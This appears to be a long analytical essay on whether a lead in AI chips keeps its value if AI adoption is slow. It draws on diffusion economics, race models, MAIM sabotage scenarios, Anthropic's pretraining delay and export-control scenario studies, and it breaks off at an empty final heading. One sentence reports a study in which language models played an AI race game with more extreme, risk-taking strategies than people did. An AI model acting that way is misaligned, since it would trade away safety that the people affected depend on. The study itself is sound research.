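Training a model to a fixed standard costs less every year, so rivals can soon afford whatever the leader has. An image classifier with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021, according to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023). The paper's model shows why a hardware lead can still keep its value.

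Let i be the money a developer spends on training compute. Hardware determines how many calculations that money buys, b = f_h(i), and algorithms determine the performance those calculations produce, p = f_a(b), so p = f_a(f_h(i)). As chips and algorithms improve, developers can reach a given performance for less money, which Pilz and his co-authors call the access effect. They can also get better performance for the same money, which Pilz and his co-authors call the performance effect. A large developer can therefore afford something better by the time a small one can afford today's best model.

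According to the paper, the performance per dollar of machine-learning chips doubled about every two years, and better algorithms halved the compute needed for image classification every nine months. Together, these rates would halve the cost of a given level of performance about every six and a half months. A developer with an eighth of the leader's budget would need three halvings, or about 20 months, to reach the leader's present level. If their budgets stayed in the same proportion, it would remain about 20 months behind.

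In this simple version the leader stays ahead without necessarily pulling further away. The gap widens if large investors increase their budgets faster than others do, as they have in the past, or if they keep their best algorithms secret. It narrows if they publish a model's parameters or someone steals them. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months since January 2026, slightly more than in October 2025. So access spreads quickly, but the leaders haven't lost their advantage. (That gap isn't purely an effect of hardware, since the companies also differ in talent, data and strategy.)

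Grunewald makes a similar point in the IAPS essay about DeepSeek-V3, which matched GPT-4's performance for roughly a tenth of the training cost. When algorithms improve, companies can train the same model with less compute, but they also train larger models and offer them to more users. He adds that companies would be selling their chips if a shortage of compute helped them by forcing engineers to be clever, as some commentators suggested after DeepSeek's success.

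Tasks with a performance ceiling are the important exception. Software could read handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy by the early 2000s, and better models have been of almost no extra use for that task since. A voice-controlled device that recognises a fixed list of commands doesn't improve when its model learns rare words. Once the leader reaches such a ceiling, it gains little from the performance effect, while the access effect keeps helping everyone else catch up. Much routine office work may have a similar ceiling, because a company that wants its invoices sorted correctly gains nothing from a model that can also prove theorems.

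Some activities reward even a tiny advantage, because the aim is to beat an opponent. Pilz and colleagues mention financial trading, lawsuits and the competition for audiences. In these activities, a lead of four months could be worth a lot to anyone who can use the new model immediately.

Pilz, Heim and Brown point out in the 2025 version of their paper that a leader near a ceiling still has an advantage because it can run more copies of the model. In their example, a large investor could deploy many copies to defend against misuse by attackers with equally good models. The same reasoning applies to an economy if it has enough work for the copies to do.

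### When the follower runs short: an illustration

The following example is the author's illustration, and its numbers are invented. Suppose the AI work done in a country each year (W) is the smaller of the compute available (C) and the work that organisations are ready to hand over to AI (R), so W = min(C, R). The leader starts with 8 units of compute and the follower with 1, and both double their compute every year. In both countries, organisations are ready to hand over 0.5 units of work at the start, and this amount either grows by 50% a year or triples each year.

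| Year | Follower's compute | Leader's compute | Readiness, growing 50% a year | Readiness, tripling | Follower's work if readiness triples | Leader's work if readiness triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 16 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 32 | 1.1 | 4.5 | 4 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 8 | 64 | 1.7 | 13.5 | 8 | 13.5 |
| 5 | 32 | 256 | 3.8 | 121.5 | 32 | 121.5 |
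| 7 | 128 | 1,024 | 8.5 | 1,093.5 | 128 | 1,024 |

If readiness grows by 50% a year, the follower never runs short. In year seven it needs only 8.5 of its 128 units. The leader has 1,024 units but gets no more work done than the follower.

If readiness triples, the follower runs short of compute in year two. The leader then does about 13% more work than the follower that year and 69% more in year three. It gets the full benefit of having eight times the compute only in year seven, when it runs short too. Wildeford's ten-to-one advantage in agents would also start small and reach tenfold only later.

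In the long run, slow adoption protects the follower only if its compute grows faster than readiness does. Suppose readiness grows by 50% a year, as in the slow case, but export controls hold the growth of the follower's compute to 40%. The follower then runs short in year eleven. If AI takes several decades to spread, that shortage would still matter, because most of the spread would lie ahead.

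Real growth rates are faster than those in the example. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* (2026) estimated that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, compared with 2.6 times for compute. Capacity grew faster largely because newer chips are better suited to running agents. A follower that can buy only older chips could therefore fall behind faster in usable capacity than in raw compute.

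The example leaves out prices. When compute is scarce its price rises, and users give up their least valuable tasks first. A follower with half the compute it wants would therefore probably lose less than half the benefit. Prices also affect readiness, since a company that wouldn't pay a dollar for a task might pay ten cents. A leader with idle chips could cut its prices and speed up adoption at home, which would give its lead some value even in the slow case.

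It also leaves out trade. In the slow case the leader has a lot of spare capacity, and a follower that ran short could rent some of it unless the leader's government refused. The leader could instead sell AI services to other countries. Heim counts foreign sales among the main things China loses by having less compute, because it has less capacity to serve foreign customers and few advanced chips to export. The leader might therefore gain customers and influence abroad from a lead that has no value at home.

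Finally, the example assumes that both countries have equally good models and organisations equally willing to adopt AI. A better model can do more jobs, so organisations will hand over more work to it. Willingness can also differ for reasons unrelated to AI, such as regulation or the supply of engineers, and here Manheim and Ding have a strong point. If a follower had spare compute and persuaded its organisations to adopt AI twice as fast, it would overtake a leader whose chips sat idle.

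### AI research doesn't wait for the economy

AI companies' own research is the most important exception, because a lab can use the results without waiting for customers. A lab also has many more experiments it would run if it had the chips. In the example's terms, readiness already exceeds compute, so a lab with eight times the research compute can do eight times the work from year zero.

Research is a large use of compute. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on compute for research and development and $2.7 billion on inference for its customers.

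Eight times as much research produces less than eight times as much progress. Economists often model research with an equation in which the rate of improvement equals R^λ × A^(1−β), where R is now the amount of research and A is the level of technology. When λ is below 1, researchers partly duplicate one another's work. If λ were 0.5, ten times the research would produce only about 3.2 times the improvement. When β is above zero, each further percentage gain takes more effort than the last because the easy ideas have already been found. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) applies this equation to automated researchers, whose number depends on the inference compute available to run them.

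Suppose two countries' research compute grows at the same rate, but one has ten times as much as the other. The equation implies that the leader's algorithms end up better by a constant factor. The gap stops widening because the leader runs into harder problems sooner, and copying by the follower then narrows it. Such a research lead is worth having, but it would not give its holder permanent dominance.

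The result changes if better AI speeds up research enough to overcome its growing difficulty. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the condition for this in terms of elasticities, which measure the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1% change in another. The condition depends on two terms. The first is how much existing algorithms help or hinder the search for new ones. The second is how much improving algorithms raises AI capabilities, multiplied by how much those capabilities speed up the search. If their sum exceeds 1, progress accelerates even without more people or compute. A developer that is ahead would then improve faster than those behind it, and its lead would grow.

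Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that AI has not yet reached the point where its progress accelerates on its own. They measure capabilities with an index that Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. For that to happen, each extra point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Since coding agents came into use, the figure has been around 9%, based on reports of how much AI helps engineers. They stress that both the data and the model are very uncertain, and they find that the figure has been rising. If it reached 15%, a hardware lead would become much more valuable, however slowly the rest of the economy was changing.

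How much hardware the research needs is also uncertain. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Whitfill and Wu, who also worked on the Cunningham paper, examines whether researchers can make up for a lack of compute by thinking harder. Their main model suggests that researchers largely can, but their other model, which accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, suggests that they hardly can at all. If the second model is right, a million brilliant AI researchers would have to wait for chips to test their ideas on. Neither answer is firm, because the data on research compute and wages were limited.

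If experiments are the bottleneck in research, the country with more chips can run more of them. If thinking can replace experiments, that country still has an advantage, because the AI systems that do the thinking also run on chips. The second case is more hopeful for a follower like China, whose many good researchers can do some of the thinking themselves. Their contribution would matter less as AI took over more of the research.

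Slow adoption could still limit the value of this research in two ways. First, AI might become very good at improving AI without becoming much better at other work. Cunningham and his co-authors discuss this possibility at length, distinguishing "narrow" capabilities, such as making training more efficient, from the "broad" ones that most of the economy needs. Second, hospitals and factories would adopt even a model with broad capabilities as slowly as any other. A government that could use such a model at once, for instance to find weaknesses in a rival's computer networks, would benefit much sooner.

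Money is the other limit. Epoch AI finds that frontier labs use less than half of the world's AI compute, so they could expand their research by taking a larger share even if the total grew slowly. OpenAI's computing power was growing about fourfold a year, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. But the labs must fund this growth from revenue or investment, and investors expect revenue eventually. If customers adopt AI too slowly, the labs will have to cut back on research, but they might not have to for years, and a lab with more chips could do a great deal of research in the meantime.

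## How slow adoption changes the incentive to race

Racing dynamics are the pressure on rivals to move faster and take more risk because each fears another will develop the technology first. If AI spreads slowly, developing it first should be worth less, so companies and governments should feel less of this pressure. This holds in the best-known model of an AI race, though some changes to the model's assumptions weaken or reverse the result.

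### A race with a single prize

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first advanced AI, which it assumes will be extremely powerful. Each team has a random level of capability, c, between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

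A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum µ represents how much skill matters compared with cutting corners, and a higher µ makes the race safer.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a team that reduces its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and beating an equally careful rival is worth s × e, where s is the safety level. But in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway, with n the number of teams, the reduction adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when s = µ/(en), and teams choose total safety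 if µ/(en) exceeds 1.

If each team knows only its own capability, the least capable teams take the most risk. If all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader chooses s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead in capability over the second team. Any more caution would make it worthwhile for the second team to take more risk and overtake. The table gives the risk of disaster from these formulas when µ is 1.

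| Teams | Enmity (e) | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0% | 39% | 10% |

Less enmity between teams always makes the race safer, and having fewer teams usually does. Surprisingly, information about where the teams stand makes it more dangerous, because a team that knows it is behind, or that a rival is close, has a reason to take risks.

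The teams would all prefer a safer race. *Racing to the Precipice* has inspired work on promises to share the winnings. One such paper, *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), gives a formula for each team's expected payoff. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and no information, each team expects a payoff of 0.25. If both took every precaution, each would expect 0.5, but either could then do better by taking fewer precautions.

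### When second place still pays

Slow adoption affects this model mainly through e, which is how much a team loses when a rival succeeds instead. Armstrong and colleagues call it enmity, but the loss can come from a missed prize as well as from hatred. If a country would get 90% as much benefit from a rival's success as from its own, e is 0.1. With two teams that know each other's capabilities, reducing e from 1 to 0.1 cuts the risk from 67% to 10%. If each team knows only its own capability, the risk falls only to 39%. In that case the teams' scores lie close together, so a team that cuts safety even slightly could overtake many possible rivals.

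How much a country loses by coming second depends on how long the leader stays ahead. Suppose adoption rises in a straight line until it is complete, yearly benefits are proportional to adoption, and a rival copies the leading model after six months. If adoption takes two years, about 6% of the benefits from those two years arrive before the rival catches up. If it takes twenty years, only 0.06% do. A ten-year lead in chips would cover 25% of the benefits of the twenty-year transition, although the leader would gain an advantage only where its rival was short of chips. Slow adoption therefore reduces the value of the short lead in models far more than that of the long lead in hardware, as in the example of the hospitals and their scan-reading model.

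A distant prize also has less influence on what companies do now. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models a race with many rounds, in which companies earn income each round and the first to finish share a large prize. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and a company can move 1.5 times as fast by ignoring safety. For a reckless company that wins alone, the prize is worth 15 per round if a careful company would need ten rounds to finish, but only 1.5 per round if a careful company would need a hundred. A reckless company loses everything in a disaster, so in a longer race it risks more steady income for the same prize.

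### Who bears the risk, and who can see it

In *Racing to the Precipice*, a disaster hurts every team. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) used a game in which only a winner could suffer the setback. Losers kept what they had earned in each round, however reckless they had been. Players who fell behind turned to unsafe choices, which makes sense under these rules. A slow race gives companies more time to fall behind, so a smaller prize may not be enough to keep them careful.

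Another recent model reverses the result about information. Fudenberg and Koh studied two firms that choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of disaster. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), they found that low risk lets racing continue forever, high risk rules it out, and hidden capabilities make it harder for firms to keep to a slower pace. The results probably differ because Armstrong's teams choose their safety levels only once. Firms that face each other repeatedly can slow down together, but each needs to see that the other is doing so. A contest lasting decades is closer to the repeated case, so inspections and disclosure would probably help more than secrecy.

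These models show which assumptions produce a race, but they can't predict what a government will do, because governments contain people with different aims and often misjudge what is at stake. Companies also try to influence that judgement. Transformer describes how Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement just after Donald Trump's 2025 inauguration to tell him that "America Must Win the AI War". A president who believes this will act as if e were high, even if adoption is slow and the true value of winning is small.

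The results can also depend on who is playing. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) tested language models in the same kind of race game and found that the models followed more extreme strategies than people did. A cabinet deciding on AI policy also lacks the clear rules and known prize that players in these games have.

### No single finish line

If AI takes decades to spread, a country has to keep improving and using it long after the first breakthrough. Dan Wang, a writer on Chinese technology quoted by the Lowy Institute, says that "there is no race with a clear end point". He wants the United States to build more power plants, revive its manufacturing and help companies use AI. He warns that otherwise China might do better once compute is no longer the main bottleneck.

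In *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), Colin Kahl argues that the United States and China could each lead in different layers of AI, an "asymmetric" form of bipolarity in which neither country wins outright. American companies have the best models, though by a narrowing margin, and most of the world's AI compute. China could gain ground by spreading slightly weaker but cheaper models abroad and by putting AI into factories, vehicles and robots. Kahl thinks the United States made this outcome more likely in December 2025, when it decided to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to approved Chinese customers.

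A country that expects to lead in one layer of AI has less to fear from coming second in another. But a lead in compute helps in the other layers, and having several contests may give governments several reasons to hurry. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, count at least five races, including races to bring AI into the economy, to bring it into national security organisations and to shape the technology other countries use. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, go further and argue that the race with China isn't worth running.

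Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, makes the most detailed case against sacrificing safety for speed. He argues that the sacrifice makes sense only if a temporary burst of speed produces a lasting lead, safety rules slow developers enough to matter, and the security gained by arriving first exceeds the new dangers.

Abiri first argues that a lead in AI does not last. On a leaderboard where users compare chatbots, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure. He attributes this to cheaper computation, open publication, leaks and researchers who change jobs. He concludes that countries are accepting "permanent risks for temporary benefits".

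A leaderboard gap doesn't measure how long one model trails another, and a small gap may still matter for difficult work. Abiri's argument also relies on fast copying rather than slow adoption, though the two reinforce each other. He accepts that a year of superiority could justify the sacrifice if it brought decisive benefits, such as a breakthrough in defence. If armies and industries take many years to adopt AI, a year of superiority is much less likely to be decisive, except in uses such as hacking that need little adoption.

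His other premises are harder to judge. He cites research on whether rules slow innovation, but much of it concerns environmental regulation, which may be a poor guide to AI. Only some of the risks are permanent, because a government can restore a safety rule it has repealed, although nobody can recall a dangerous model once its parameters are public.

### A longer contest for users and infrastructure

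Slow adoption may also turn the race from a sprint into a long struggle over whose chips, models and standards other countries use. According to Asia Society, most Chinese models are designed for Nvidia chips, but developers are adapting some new ones to Chinese chips. In the long term, China plans to offer foreign customers chips, models and standards as a single package. A health ministry that builds its systems around one country's package would find it expensive to switch, so the supplier could keep the contract long after rivals had copied the model.

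In the twenty-year example, only 2.5% of adoption happens in the first six months. An early lead doesn't settle the contest, because most customers have yet to choose. Companies have to compete for new customers every year, so the pressure to race lasts much longer than it would for a single prize, though it is weaker at any moment.

Competition for customers can reward responsible behavior. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a "Race to the Top" in which companies copy each other's responsible practices. He asks people who join Anthropic because of such a practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in it. Customers sometimes have a similar effect. Amodei has an obvious stake in this account, though he also accepts that commercial pressure can produce a race to the bottom. The market probably rewards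 safety best when buyers can see it. For example, a hospital will notice if a model misreads scans, but not if its developer has left the model easy to steal.

A rival that expects to fall behind slowly but permanently may also attack while it still can, but it has less reason to attack early than one that expects a sudden decline. Suppose a rival expects to lose 30 units of influence, and would lose 10 by attacking. If it would lose all 30 next year, attacking now may look worthwhile. If it would lose 2 a year for fifteen years, it would lose less by waiting another year than by attacking, and the leader would have time to offer it a better deal. The reason to attack early is stronger if something makes the decline sudden, as the oil embargo of 1941 did for Japan and a complete ban on chips could do for a country whose economy already relied on AI.

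### Sabotage and the need for a fast takeoff

Alexandr Wang, who had paid for the advertisement about winning the AI war, co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), which warns that the mere pursuit of a decisive weapon could tempt rivals to act "before their window closes". Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, once proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme.

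*Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that states will sabotage any AI project that threatens their survival, and calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A state would start by spying on the project. It could then secretly corrupt the model or its training data, launch overt cyberattacks on the data centre's cooling or power systems, and finally bomb the site. Burying a large data centre would add years to its construction and still leave it open to hackers and insiders. If each state knows that its rivals can do all this, none should dare to bid for dominance. In this respect MAIM would weaken the incentive to race, because a project that came close to winning would invite an attack.

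This part of the argument depends on AI improving very quickly. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at 100 times human speed. Even if these copies sped up progress only tenfold, they would fit a decade of AI development into a year. A rival that waited to see the result might be too late to respond. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* makes a similar argument, in which China must choose between permanent subordination and an attack on American data centres. That argument also depends on superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost everything.

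If AI spreads gradually, a saboteur has no obvious target. The advantage comes from thousands of firms using AI that runs in ordinary data centres, and destroying enough of these centres to matter would be close to an act of war. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves want states to spare data centres that only run consumer services. Gradual progress also provides no clear moment to strike. MAIM therefore does little to restrain a slow contest, though states also have less reason to attack during one.

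Several of their other claims don't depend on a fast takeoff. They argue that access to AI chips may come to define a nation's power, and that countries should manufacture chips at home in case they lose their supply from Taiwan. They also want to keep chips and dangerous models away from terrorists, and they warn that people may gradually hand control to AI systems because competitors are doing so. Slow adoption gives governments more time to deal with these problems but doesn't remove them.

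### Anthropic's six-week delay

A developer that is ahead can use some of its lead to be more careful. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment (how well its behaviour fits human intentions) and to protect its parameters from theft. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that no particular incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic had raised $81 billion in its stock market debut eleven days earlier, so it had new investors to please but also plenty of money to fund a delay.

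*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial". He said the leading American companies were rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of that lead over China. One commenter under the post wondered whether Anthropic had finished training other models and would have used the time to refine them anyway. But *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company was also moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, which would be a lot of effort just to disguise a normal pause.

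The delay has much less effect on when dangerous AI arrives. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports modelling by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. The median estimate was that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days, which the group thought slightly too low. Anthropic's smaller experiments continue during the delay, and Amodei expects them to make up some of the lost time. The forecast depends on how much those experiments contribute to progress, which outsiders can't easily measure.

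Another of Anthropic's measures could have a larger effect. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. Lifland estimated that waiting 14 days for each model throughout the period of rapid progress would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Using a model from Lifland's group, Gould and Bostock (2026) found in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days, and that a 60-day wait, which Amodei wants the law to require, would delay it by about four months. During each wait, researchers would keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

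Both estimates fall well short of the extra "year or two" that Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, said could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks many years are needed, far more than the American lead over China, and so wants an international agreement. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies had called for the tools to make one possible. Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), said every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

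Anthropic's decision fits the version of *Racing to the Precipice* in which everyone knows who is ahead and the leader can maintain a safety level of Δ/e without losing, where Δ is its lead and e is how much a rival loses by coming second. A larger lead leaves more room for caution, which is an argument for keeping an advantage in chips. But halving e has the same effect as doubling Δ. Export controls may increase Δ while making the rival more afraid of losing, and if e rises proportionally more than Δ, the leader has less room for caution.

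## Scenario studies and expert surveys

Governments have to choose chip policies before they know how far AI will advance or how easily rivals will copy it. Scenario studies help them compare how a policy would work out in several different futures. *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Sullivan and Feldman, 2026), a Foreign Affairs article, provides a useful framework for judging export controls. Jake Sullivan was US National Security Adviser from 2021 to 2025, when the Biden administration introduced the controls, so he has a reason to defend them. Tal Feldman is a law student who used to build AI systems for the US government.

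### Eight possible worlds

Sullivan and Feldman distinguish eight possible worlds, based on three questions with two possible answers each. Will AI accelerate towards superintelligence, or will its progress level off for a long time? When one country makes a breakthrough, is it hard or easy for others to catch up? Is China racing to the frontier, or is it spending its money elsewhere because it expects to copy the results later?

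If progress levels off, they expect AI to be "bounded and jagged", perhaps superb at mathematics or coding but weak at judgement and some physical work. They give explicit advice on chip controls for only four of the worlds, and China is racing in all four.

| World | AI progress | Catching up | Advice on chip controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Superintelligence | Hard | Tighten them as far as the government can enforce them, at every stage of the chip supply chain |
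| Three | Superintelligence | Easy | Useless if China has its own alternative to American chips; otherwise a way to buy time |
| Five | Plateau | Hard | Still valuable for slowing China, as long as they don't get in the way of American sales to other countries |
| Seven | Plateau | Easy | Less useful, and in extreme cases harmful to the spread of American AI |

Controls are still valuable in World Five, which differs from World One only in that superintelligence never arrives. They do little more than buy time in World Three, which differs from World One only in that catching up is easy. The case for controls is therefore stronger when catching up is hard, even without superintelligence, than when superintelligence arrives but catching up is easy. People who argue about chips can easily miss this because they mostly argue about how soon powerful AI will arrive.

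This finding makes sense because a ban works only if the rival can't get what is withheld some other way. Superintelligence raises the stakes, but a ban on American chips is still ineffective if China can reach the same result without them.

The framework is less clear about what "catching up" means. A country can catch up by copying models, by learning to make advanced chips, or both. Sullivan and Feldman recognise this distinction in World Three, where controls keep some value if China is catching up through theft or distillation. In World Seven they drop the distinction and assume that China could get around the controls by replicating American technology, even though a copied model still needs chips to run on.

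Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) rated China level with the G7 countries and their partners in AI models but far behind them in semiconductors, in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a study by the research firm Rhodium Group. If progress levelled off now, the world would be somewhere between Five and Seven. Controls couldn't keep good models out of China, but they could limit how widely China used them if its firms wanted more AI than its chips could supply.

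The framework also has no question about the speed of adoption. AI could become superintelligent while hospitals take fifteen years to reorganise around it, or it could level off and spread quickly. World Eight is probably closest to what people who expect gradual diffusion have in mind. There, AI resembles earlier technologies, advances are easy to copy, and China isn't racing. Sullivan and Feldman compare it to the contest over 5G mobile networks, in which deployment and scale mattered most. They want American and allied systems to become the world's default infrastructure, but they don't say whether the US should keep restricting chips.

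They advise governments to choose the world they think most likely, test each policy against it, and then hedge against the worst of the others. World One is the most dangerous, but it requires three things to be true at once. If each had a 70% chance and they were independent, World One would have a 34% chance. They aren't independent, because China is more likely to race if it believes superintelligence is near. Export controls also affect how hard it is to catch up, so they partly create the conditions that make them valuable.

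Sullivan and Feldman also want governments to consider which policies they could reverse. A government can lift a ban on chip sales a year later, but it can't recall chips that have already been sold. That favours caution about selling, although a long ban can also have permanent effects. If it leads China to build a competitive chip industry, that industry will remain after the ban ends.

### The case for loosening controls

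Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) appeared in February, two months after Donald Trump decided to license sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, which Sullivan had called "nuts". Brookings argued that the strict controls made sense only if more computing power would soon produce superintelligence, because delaying China by a few years might then have given the United States a permanent advantage. But scaling seemed to have "hit a wall", so the main reason for the controls had gone. They would still shut American companies out of the top end of the world's largest chip market and leave it to Chinese suppliers.

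Brookings cited Sullivan and Feldman's article as evidence that the case for controls depends on superintelligence, but Brookings described only the article's World One. In World Five, there is no superintelligence, but controls are still valuable. So the framework doesn't imply that controls should loosen even if superintelligence is a long way off.

Brookings makes a better argument from its evidence about Chinese models. DeepSeek and Alibaba developed very capable models despite the controls, and Zhipu (Z.ai) built GLM-5 entirely with Chinese chips. If this means catching up is easy, the world looks more like World Seven, where controls achieve less, and the argument would hold no matter how far off superintelligence is.

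The evidence that catching up is easy is mixed, though. Heim expected good Chinese models even under strict controls, so GLM-5 alone doesn't show that China has enough chips for its whole economy. Anthropic also cites reports that DeepSeek trained its latest model on banned American chips and that Alibaba trains its best models on American chips in South-East Asia. If these reports are true, the two companies succeeded more because of gaps in the controls than because they could do without American hardware.

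Brookings' main reason for thinking superintelligence could be far away was a premise about scaling that has not held up. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, and that month Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs with it than they had in all of 2025. The evaluator METR found in November 2026, from OpenAI's records, that pretraining had also sped up. Superintelligence could still be far away, since fast progress can stop.

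*Diffuse and Democratize* (Masoud, 2026), a student essay from Georgetown University, reached almost the opposite conclusion about slow progress. Masoud argued that if AI advances quickly and is easy to copy, extra compute gives "a temporary advantage at best", but if progress is slower and bottlenecks persist, control of chips and data centres becomes crucial because smaller countries come to depend on whoever owns them. He changed both the speed of progress and the ease of copying, so his comparison can't show which matters more, though in Sullivan and Feldman's framework it is the ease of copying.

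### How soon China can make its own chips

*US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, a 2025 brief from the International Center for Law & Economics, puts more weight on time. It compares two visions of the future and says it advocates neither.

In the "short-term advancement" vision, transformative AI arrives within two or three years. China may develop or copy the models, but without enough advanced chips it can't run them at the scale needed for large economic or military gains. In the "long-term independence" vision, transformative AI takes ten years or more. By then China makes its own advanced chips, and the controls have mainly cost Nvidia revenue and sped up its Chinese competitors. ICLE quotes the chip analyst Dylan Patel, who expected the restrictions to make China win in the long term "unless AI does something in the short-term".

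These visions leave out other combinations. ICLE pairs slow AI adoption with fast progress in Chinese chipmaking, but both could be slow. The strategic value of a hardware lead depends on whether China matches the best chips before AI has finished spreading, so a forecast about AI alone can't determine it.

Some of the people ICLE quotes don't fit neatly into either vision. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, took AI executives' forecasts seriously but added a few years to account for their incentives, and arrived at around 2030 or slightly later. Ben Thompson, a technology analyst, wanted to allow sales of finished chips while tightening controls on the equipment used to make them. His plan is designed for a long contest, in which Chinese companies would keep buying American chips and China would find it harder to build factories that could make replacements.

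ICLE also describes how chip controls could raise the risk of a war over Taiwan, a danger that has little to do with how fast AI improves. China and the United States both depend on chips from TSMC in Taiwan, which gives each a reason to avoid a war there. If controls cut China off from those chips, it would have less to lose by attacking, while the United States would still have a great deal to lose. The danger would last as long as that imbalance did, so a slow transition would prolong it.

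### Scenarios from AI companies

Writers choose how a scenario ends, so a scenario can't show that its ending is likely. Many writers acknowledge this. CFG, a European think tank, describes the scenarios in *Advanced AI possible futures* as "not predictive". The Atlantic Council wrote *Three worlds in 2035* mainly to explore how today's decisions could improve or damage the world ten years later. *AI 2027* is unusual in aiming for "predictive accuracy", though it too presents itself as one of many possible futures.

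Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028 are closer to policy arguments. They assume that transformative AI arrives by then and that a lead in compute compounds. In the first scenario, the United States stops Chinese labs from smuggling chips or renting them abroad, disrupts distillation and speeds up its own adoption of AI. American models are 12 to 24 months more advanced than Chinese ones.

In the second scenario, the United States doesn't act, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China also adopts AI faster across its economy and armed forces, which shifts the balance of power in its favour even though its models are slightly worse. China competes abroad with older, cheaper chips. It can spare these because it meets demand at home partly with American chips that its companies buy, smuggle or use remotely.

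That last step matters even if adoption is slow, because Chinese companies could win foreign customers this way over twenty years. This part of Anthropic's case could therefore hold without transformative AI arriving by 2028, but only if foreign customers want enough AI for the supply of chips to limit sales.

Anthropic's scenarios change several policies at once, so they can't show how much of the difference between them comes from chips. There is no scenario in which the United States tightens controls but China still adopts AI faster, or in which the United States loosens controls and stays well ahead. Anthropic recommends tighter controls, action against distillation and support for American AI exports, all of which would help it against Chinese competitors.

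OpenAI, which has similar commercial interests, treats compute and adoption as separate factors. Brannen's *AI Global Scenario-Planning* describes four futures that OpenAI's Intelligence & Investigations team thought possible within two years. In "America's AI Century", the United States leads in both compute and adoption. In "Global AI with Chinese Characteristics", looser export controls, Chinese breakthroughs and an American slowdown put China ahead in models, chips and adoption.

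The other two futures are more informative because the country that does better at adoption comes out ahead without needing the stronger position in compute. In "The US Standard", American data centre construction slows, but American companies still dominate world markets because customers trust them and the United States has strong alliances. In "China's AI+ World", the United States keeps adding compute while China gains customers through lower costs, models adapted to their needs and large-scale deployment.

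This result follows mostly from how OpenAI set up the exercise, so it is weak support for the view that chips matter less than adoption. The exercise treated compute and adoption as separate variables, which let it describe a country with little new compute and a huge number of users. In practice, that combination is plausible only if each user needs fairly little compute or the leading country can rent capacity elsewhere.

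### Two policies compared

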